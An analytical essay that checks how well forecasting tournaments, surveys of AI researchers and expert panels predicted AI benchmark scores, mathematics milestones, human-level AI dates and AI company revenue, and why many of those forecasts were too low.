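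The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about distant risks deserved more trust, so they compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the danger to humanity by 2100. The correlations were close to zero. Participants who were right about MATH in 2024, for example, tended to be about as worried about AI as those who were wrong.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

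The AI questions in the two exercises discussed so far were mostly about test scores, but the Metaculus tournament covered a wider range. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned it in 2019 and offered prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear outcomes. Prieto (2023) analysed the crowd's final forecast on each of these in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

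Prieto calculated the percentile at which each outcome fell in the crowd's distribution. If a crowd has no bias, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. The 69 outcomes were spread evenly overall, but when Prieto divided the questions into four categories, he found errors that had cancelled out in the total. Benchmark scores were higher than the crowd had expected, while measures of computing hardware and the number of papers published in various fields of machine learning were lower. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than forecast, but chance could explain the difference.

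The overestimates were large. When the crowd was too optimistic, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile of its forecast more than half the time. With well-calibrated forecasts, that would happen only one time in five.

Prieto raises problems with reading these results as early evidence that AI does better on tests than in the world. Some of the hardware questions were about the TOP500, a list of the fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the leading machines had none of the graphics chips used for AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend on conference deadlines more than on growth in research. A forecaster could be wrong about both supercomputers and paper counts and still have a sound view of what AI would be used for. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, or too soon afterwards to provide much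 evidence about their effects.

The crowd's accuracy was poor by the website's own standards. Prieto used a log score, which is higher when a forecast puts more probability near the true value and zero when it treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions of the same type, and about three in ten forecasts scored below zero. Scores were no worse on longer-range questions and no better on questions with more forecasters. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual or attracted less careful work.

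Older Metaculus results also suggest that forecasters don't always underestimate AI. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak, inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. Prieto found no bias in either direction across 34 resolved questions from a smaller tournament, which began in late 2019 and included leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. The large, well-documented underestimates concern benchmarks, and the most dramatic came with the language models of 2022 and later.

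### Few independent events

Many of the misses in the three exercises have the same cause. A record score cannot fall, so a single result can make the forecasts for several years too low. Two research papers made all four of the 2021 entrants' MATH forecasts too low. Minerva's 50.3% exceeded their forecast for 2022 as well as those for 2023 (21%) and 2024 (31%), and OpenAI's result in 2023 exceeded their forecast of 52% for 2025.

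The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has the same weakness. If forecasters are calibrated, the probabilities they assign to outcomes at least as high as the real ones should average about 50%. On the four AI questions, the superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of averaging 9.7% or less, and about a 1 in 25 chance of averaging 24.6% or less. If one cause drove all four, those chances would be roughly 1 in 10 and 1 in 4. The truth is somewhere in between, and probably nearer to a single cause, because general progress in language models raised scores on all four tasks. The superforecasters' record is a bad sign on either assumption, but the experts' record could easily be bad luck.

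Hypermind's entrants, Samotsvety and the superforecasters all underestimated how much language models would improve, even though they had different incentives and used different software. A careless crowd or a badly designed contest is therefore unlikely to explain the whole error. But the same few models caused most of the surprise, so the shared error is only weak evidence that the next forecast will also be too low. Steinhardt's follow-up, made soon after the news of Minerva, was too high on one benchmark and too low on the other.

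Extending a trend would not have reliably fixed the forecasts either. In 2021 there was hardly any trend on MATH to extend, and after Minerva a straight-line extrapolation gave 85%, about 15 points too high. Steinhardt judged from other benchmarks that progress would slow, and lowering his forecast to account for this made it more accurate.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of which kinds of forecaster do best. Questions about the nearer future would provide results sooner, but they would provide more independent evidence only if they covered different things, as the Metaculus questions did.

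The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has more questions due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Both groups put the cost of the most expensive training run by then at only $100 million to $180 million.

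## What did surveys of AI researchers predict, and what happened?

In 2021 Steinhardt could judge what other AI researchers expected only from conversations. Four large surveys provide better evidence. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, ran the first three in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also from AI Impacts, presents the fourth, which used almost the same questions. Researchers answered it in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

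### Who answered

The surveys go to people who have published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team writes to every author whose address it can find, describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and pays people to respond.

In 2023, 15% of those invited took part. For the latest round, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (about 10%), according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. They kept 1,580 replies after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

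| Survey | Respondents | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted its value because 85% of the people invited ignored it, and researchers with no worries about AI may not have opened it. AI Impacts replies that about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, and that people who had hardly thought about very advanced AI gave the same median risk of human extinction as everyone else. This is a good defence of the answers about risk, but it does little to support the predicted dates. The available evidence about nonrespondents suggests that those dates are, if anything, slightly too late. People who took their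 first degree in Asia expected human-level AI sooner and were less likely to respond. Researchers at the leading AI companies see new models first, and Portfolio reports that they are probably underrepresented too, because their companies now publish less at the six venues the survey drew from.

### How the wording changes the answers

The organisers give some respondents a probability and ask for a year ("when will there be a 50% chance?"), and give others a year and ask for a probability. Each person answers three such questions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves into one. The headline date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. Fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement, which may be why some accounts give the 2022 result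 as 2059 and others as 2060.

The choice of question matters much more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* estimates that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

In the 2024 survey, AI researchers' forecasts differed by 56 years depending on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and it concerns what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Other respondents forecast when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is a collection of tasks,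 so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the forecast was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by arguing that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But AI Impacts defines full automation by what machines "could be built" to do, so this explanation works only if respondents misread the question. The survey's organisers say they don't know why the gap is so large. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the researchers' view is leaving out their other answer to nearly the same question.

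### Milestones from 2016 and 2022

The surveys also ask when AI will be able to do specific tasks. It is easier to check whether AI can do one of these tasks than whether it has reached human level, though nobody decides this by a fixed rule, as the organisers of forecasting tournaments do. Planned Obsolescence compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with what had happened by mid-2023.

The 2016 respondents were reasonably well calibrated overall, but their errors in different fields offset each other. Progress in games and robotics was slower than they expected, while progress in language, including programming, was faster. Prieto found similar offsetting errors in the Metaculus tournament. A researcher who relied on the 2016 forecasts would have underestimated progress in language models, the field that soon mattered most.

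The 2022 respondents did worse. They thought AI was years away from writing an essay for a high-school history class, or from answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert when the facts were easy to find online. Planned Obsolescence counts both as achieved within months, by ChatGPT and GPT-4. The claim about essays is hard to dispute. The claim about beating experts is weaker because ChatGPT made things up, and a strict judge might not have counted it as achieved until a later model.

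Some of the abilities that researchers in the 2022 survey placed years in the future already existed inside OpenAI when they answered. The 2023 survey took place in October, and AI Impacts puts the previous one fourteen months earlier, in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. The researchers' error was therefore partly about what AI could already do, and better reasoning about trends would not have corrected all of it.

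Several well-known researchers said afterwards that the pace of progress had surprised them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought it would be "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind", and in 2023 he described a kind of terror at the speed of the change. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate hearing that he and many others had been "surprised by the giant leap realized by systems like ChatGPT". Planned Obsolescence quotes both men. Many academics told its author much the same in private, and some of them were surprised by GPT-4 even after using ChatGPT.

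Researchers' statements of surprise are weaker evidence than the surveys. They are made after the event, and journalists have little reason to quote a researcher who wasn't surprised. Hofstadter was also talking about minds, and a program can pass an exam without having a mind. Still, Bengio had spent his career on the methods behind ChatGPT, so ignorance of the field can't explain his surprise.

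After that experience the 2023 respondents moved their forecasts, but unevenly. VentureBeat reported that the expected date came forward for 21 of 32 tasks.

### An unsolved mathematics problem by 2054

One task that respondents still expected to be far off was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The 2023 respondents expected AI to do this in 27 years, in 2050, and to prove theorems that a top journal would publish in 22 years. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for the open problem was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

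Between the two surveys, the predicted date for human-level AI moved five years closer, while the date for solving the open mathematics problem moved slightly further away. The 2024 answers imply that machines would do every task better than people by 2042 but take another twelve years to solve such a problem. Both forecasts could be right, because human mathematicians have also failed for decades. The gap may only reflect the survey's design, since in 2023 the organisers showed most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents. If they did the same in 2024, between about 80 and 800 people answered the mathematics question, and many of them may never have seen the one about human-level AI.

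Other groups expected a solution sooner, but not in 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd, a writer on AI accused of believing the companies' hype, gave 7% for the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that such advances were coming, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

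On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had produced a solution. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's proof concludes that such a flow can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the equations can sometimes "blow up".

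### What mathematicians have checked

OpenAI released a paper and a second version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A computer accepts Lean code only if each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it, so a hidden gap in the logic is very unlikely. People have to check whether the statement at the end of the code is really the Navier–Stokes problem, because the computer cannot. They also have to check whether the code and the paper contain the same argument.

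They don't, according to a study published on 6 October by an outside team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the problem is probably not fatal, because the Lean code does seem to represent a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. As of November, the Lean code had passed its computer check, but mathematicians were still trying to follow the written proof. Todd expects full validation to take perhaps several years.

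Who deserves the credit is also in dispute. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reports that the mathematicians on the other side had published machine-checkable proofs, while OpenAI announced its result on a call with reporters. The headline was wrong by the end of the day, because OpenAI's announcement, which has the same date, links to both versions of the proof. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports rumours about where the proof came from and says that OpenAI denies all the allegations. If human work contributed more than OpenAI admits, the result might not meet the survey's milestone, but it would probably still meet the expert panel's easier one, which also counts substantial help from AI.

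The case against the 2054 forecast no longer depends on this one proof. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model on 6 October, The Next Web reported. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Todd writes that AI had by then solved hundreds more important open problems, but no one outside the company had confirmed that many.

Three more results followed on 26 October. One proves the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how waves concentrate. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. OpenAI released both with Lean versions. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reported that independent review was still to come, with three computer scientists from San Diego and MIT leading the review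 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis result.

The remaining result concerns another Millennium problem, which asks for a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory is sound. It convened five outside physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem. They have published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand".

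Any one of these results, if it is correct and the machine did the work, would meet the survey's milestone within two years instead of about thirty. That is a large miss, but the median alone doesn't show how badly the respondents judged the odds, because their distributions for distant events are very wide. In 2023 they gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. People with a median of 2054 for the mathematics problem could easily have allowed a few per cent for 2026. If the Navier–Stokes proof stands, the expert panel's 10% for 2027 would get a Brier score of 0.81, which is poor but reflects only one outcome.

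Todd says his forecast missed because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, offers a reason why that gap was smaller than it looked. The new proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. On his account, part of the problem had stayed open for lack of labour, which AI companies can supply in enormous quantities. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for Navier–Stokes as 10,000 agents and 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work if all of them ran throughout.

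A forecaster who judges how hard a problem is for AI by how long it has been open will therefore predict too late a date whenever what the problem lacked was effort. Witten doesn't think every problem is like this. He sees no comparable earlier work to build on for the mass gap, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

### Dates for human-level AI

The mathematics forecast can at least be compared with something. Forecasts of human-level AI mostly can't, although people quote them far more often.

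The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and superforecasters gave later dates than the latest survey's 2042. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Both dates assume that human-level AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. That puts the experts' overall chance of arrival by 2050 at roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so their median without that assumption would be later than 2050.

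The institute's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. That definition leaves out most manual work, so it should be easier to meet than the survey's "every task", yet the panel's date is later. Questions about occupations also produced much later dates in the AI Impacts surveys, so wording may again explain part of the difference.

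Nobody can score any of these forecasts yet. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2045, that will be only weak evidence against a median forecast of 2042. The probabilities researchers gave for earlier dates don't help much either. In 2023, they gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027. If it has not arrived by the end of that year, their forecast will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but a forecast of 0% would earn a perfect score of 0.

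An early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be more informative, but only if people could agree that it had happened. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, and 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small, but the disagreement among researchers given the same definition suggests that it will be hard to settle whether a forecast of AGI has come true.

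### What the moving dates show

Changes in the forecasts are informative even before we can check the forecasts themselves. Well-calibrated forecasters can't predict which way they will next revise a probability, because if they could, they should revise it now. Between August 2022 and October 2023, the survey's date for human-level AI moved about 12 years earlier, and its date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Shifts that large mean researchers had seen something they did not expect, probably ChatGPT and GPT-4.

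All three revisions between the four surveys also moved the date for human-level AI earlier. This is consistent with researchers repeatedly underreacting to new evidence, but three revisions are few, and one moved the date by only two years. The pool of researchers also changed in 2023. The revisions show that opinion changed, but they can't establish that 2042 is any closer to the truth than 2061 was.

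Forecasts on Metaculus have recently moved later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the forecast time to artificial general intelligence there had shortened from about 50 years to about five as of 2025, or roughly 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system was October 2032, even though benchmark scores had risen sharply in the meantime.

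A forecast date can slip without forecasters losing confidence. Suppose they believe that human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year if it has not arrived already. The median wait is then 6.6 years. After two years without it, the median wait is still 6.6 years, so the median date has moved two years later even though nobody has changed their mind about the pace of progress. The Metaculus date slipped slightly more than it would have under this assumption, but the starting figure of five years is rounded, which could account for the difference.

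The forecasts also depend on the rules for resolving each question. Some of the Metaculus questions include robotics tests, and a question that requires several abilities can't resolve until AI has all of them. If forecasters already expected robotics to come last, record scores in mathematics and coding make the predicted date only slightly earlier.

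## Have forecasts made since late 2024 been more accurate?

Unlike forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, many shorter-range forecasts made since late 2024 can now be checked, enough of them to allow a comparison with the tournaments of 2021 and 2022. Forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead were much more accurate than before. Some forecasts for later years have already turned out far too low, and most forecasters underestimated how much money AI companies would earn.

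### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a publication that follows AI progress, invited people to forecast what would happen in 2025. Its survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, while the survey was open, so later respondents had more information than earlier ones.

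Most respondents heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience of AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected human-level AI by 2030. AI Impacts' survey that December used nearly the same definition and produced a median forecast of 2042. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

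| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60, then 0.61 with o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
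| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level | Medium | 40% likely | OpenAI dropped the category |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
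| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that a model starts with, and 1 is the score of human experts.

The respondents anticipated most of the year's progress on benchmarks. At the median, they predicted 57% of the rise on Cybench and 74% of the rise on OSWorld, and they expected a larger rise on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. By the same measure, entrants in Steinhardt's 2021 contest predicted only 13% of the first year's rise on MATH.

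The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and around 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after the announcement. The combined median was 40%, closer to the result than either group's median.

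The RE-Bench outcome is less certain than the table suggests, because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, which would mean the forecast was too low. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, so its description of the forecast as "fairly close" is now a little generous. A July update also altered most of OSWorld's tasks, and a tenth of its tasks depend on live web pages, which can change.

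A few dozen respondents explained their reasoning. On Cybench, some said only that the benchmark looked hard and did not extrapolate from the trend in scores. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would invite scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were competing hard for high scores and that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Both points were reasonable, but the 88% forecast was slightly higher than the share of problems that at least one of the models tested by Epoch AI had solved, which was 87%.

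Respondents could add 80% intervals. About 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, very close to the intended 80%. Coverage ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. However, fewer than four in ten respondents gave usable intervals, and all of those intervals concerned the same five results.

### Risk levels and public concern

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates the dangers of its models as low, medium, high or critical. It raised its rating in all three areas that it kept in the framework. The median forecasts put the chances of these increases at 60%, 65% and 30%, which gives Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, where lower is better. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

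Three related questions are too few to show that the respondents lacked insight. OpenAI also sets its own risk levels, so respondents had to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities. They did worst on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many doubted that a model could devise a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered a model that helps people who have basic training create a known kind of threat, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met that condition.

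Public concern rose much less than respondents expected. Some who forecast 5% or more thought that job losses and fears about safety would alarm Americans during 2025. Epoch AI thinks most people probably just picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%, so this miss doesn't show much about how they thought AI would affect society.

### Why the revenue forecast was half the outcome

Annualised revenue is a company's recent revenue converted to a yearly rate, for example by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. The three companies' combined annualised revenue reached almost double the respondents' median forecast, and only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained it.

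The survey contributed to the error by giving respondents an outdated starting figure. The $4.7 billion on the form used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure on the form. Applying the same growth to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the old figure could account for nearly half of the miss when measured as a ratio. The rest came from underestimating growth, since many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold.

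Some respondents may have misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which would be lower. Epoch AI doubts this mattered much, because nine of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year's total.

Anthropic grew fastest, but its growth explains only part of the miss. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $9 billion at the end. That leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI and xAI, more than the respondents had forecast for all three companies.

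Anthropic also underestimated its own sales. In 2025, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that the company had passed $4 billion in annualised revenue and should easily beat its main projection of $2 billion for the year.

### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The AI Digest survey covered one year and attracted people who already followed AI closely. The Forecasting Research Institute chose participants more carefully for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered roughly monthly surveys since June 2025. The institute looked for experts whom policymakers might consult, and found them through citation counts, conference papers, company and think-tank staff lists, and recommendations from other invitees. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI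 industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists who completed at least one of the first three surveys.

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had been unusually engaged in earlier studies. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters receive $1,000, with prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

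People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. The institute weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and its main results hardly changed. The people who declined may also differ from respondents in ways that the institute did not record, and weighting can't correct for those.

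Most LEAP questions concern measurable outcomes, but the panel's later opinions will settle some of them. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel's results, objected that respondents had predicted how panelists would vote among three scenarios. A forecast that 23% of panelists will choose a scenario does not mean that the scenario has a 23% chance of happening. The institute then changed the wording of its report.

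### The panel's forecasts and the results so far

| Question | Median forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | Experts 33% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
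| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work that generative AI assists, end of 2025 | Most forecasters about 4% | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecasts date from mid-2025, when the record was 19% (18.7% in Epoch AI's own test). The AI Digest survey listed a higher figure, 24%, which came from OpenAI's own test of o3. Only 23% of experts expected models to reach 90% by the end of 2030. According to Todd, AI reached 94% in September 2026, more than four years before that date.

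The test had changed by then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If none of those problems had been answerable before the update, a score of 94% on the corrected set would equal about 55% on the old one. In that extreme case, the score would not beat the experts' 2030 forecast, but most of the errors were probably less serious. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was too low either way, because the record was already 40% at the end of 2025, before the corrections.

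The experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, proved too low even sooner. The experts made them in November and December 2025, and soon afterwards GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching their median forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd says the record was 53% by the end of 2025. The institute's figure is for one model on problems from the third quarter of 2025, so Todd may have used a later result or a different set of problems.

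A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. With so few problems, one more correct answer raises a score by almost seven points. The question also counts the highest score on any set, so a lucky result can raise the outcome but a later, worse one can't lower it. A forecaster should have allowed for this, and the experts' 14% was only about two problems out of 15.

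The panel was still forecasting the 80% time horizon when a new result arrived. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, and METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the model's horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes, slightly below the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters for the end of the year. The essay on Ramez Naam's site put the same model at about four hours, which would already have exceeded both medians. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, perhaps because he uses the model's release date.

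The experts' longer-range forecast is harder to justify. They gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours in April to the 3.4 hours they forecast for December, but then only every 39 months to reach eight hours by the end of 2030. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, with a doubling every 20 months after 2026, and the public's median was 2037. Medians from separate questions don't have to be perfectly consistent, and METR has trouble measuring long horizons, but these forecasts imply a sharp slowdown beginning within a year.

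The forecast for AI at work missed for a different reason. The institute told respondents that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in late 2024, based on an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Respondents who predicted 4% for the end of 2025 expected usage to double from 2%, while growth from 4.1% to the reported 5.7% is about 40%. If 4.1% and 5.7% are comparable, these respondents overestimated growth but still predicted too low a level of usage.

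### Revenue in 2026

By July, revenue had already passed the $90 billion that superforecasters had predicted for the end of 2026. In August, You and Bye reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, and that Anthropic's had more than tripled in the first quarter. Todd estimated Anthropic's revenue at about $65 billion in September. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, projected only $38 billion for the largest AI company that month.

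Extending the revenue trend worked better. In 2026 Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue since each had passed $1 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, so Anthropic would overtake OpenAI by mid-2026 if both trends held. Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast revenue, because such fast growth often slows as companies get bigger. The Information reported that both companies also expected slower growth.

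There was already some evidence of a slowdown. Epoch AI found that a curve with a bend in July 2025 fitted Anthropic's data moderately better than one without. Growth after the bend was sevenfold a year, which put the crossover in December 2026. On the figures from Todd and from You and Bye, Anthropic was ahead by September at the latest. Its revenue was also above the faster curve of tenfold annual growth, which would have taken it from $9 billion at the start of the year to about $50 billion by the end of September. OpenAI's revenue was close to its trend.

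Todd's median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. He says this may turn out to be his only forecast that was too optimistic.

### Which groups came closest?

Todd compared the groups in October 2026, looking back over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He thought company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. After joining LEAP in August 2025, he made formal forecasts that were more bullish than most of the panel's.

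Todd graded his own forecasts and chose which questions to discuss. By his count, three of his five forecasts were within his intervals and two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. If his intervals cover the middle half of his distribution, the range LEAP usually collects, three out of five is about what a calibrated forecaster would get. Some of the questions run to the end of 2026, so he was scoring them early. He also reports that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Including more questions like these would make forecasters look more accurate.

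The evidence for Todd's ranking is strongest for the public. In LEAP's first three surveys, the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of 68 forecasts and more in 21%. The institute found that experts and superforecasters usually agree, and that experts tend to expect more progress when they don't. But superforecasters expected faster progress on the time horizon, especially for eight-hour tasks. Todd's claim that superforecasters did worse than experts therefore depends on the questions he picked, although it matches the AI results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

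### Skill or a fast year?

The AI Digest respondents may have predicted benchmark scores well because they were good at extending trends, or because they expected fast progress in a year when progress happened to be fast.

Several people with a record in AI forecasting finished near the top, which is evidence of skill. Out of 413 entrants, Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. Three AI Futures Project staff came 10th, 16th and 41st. These examples are a biased selection, since the group names only staff who agreed to be identified. The group also helped run the contest, and one of its members, Eli Lifland, chose the scoring method.

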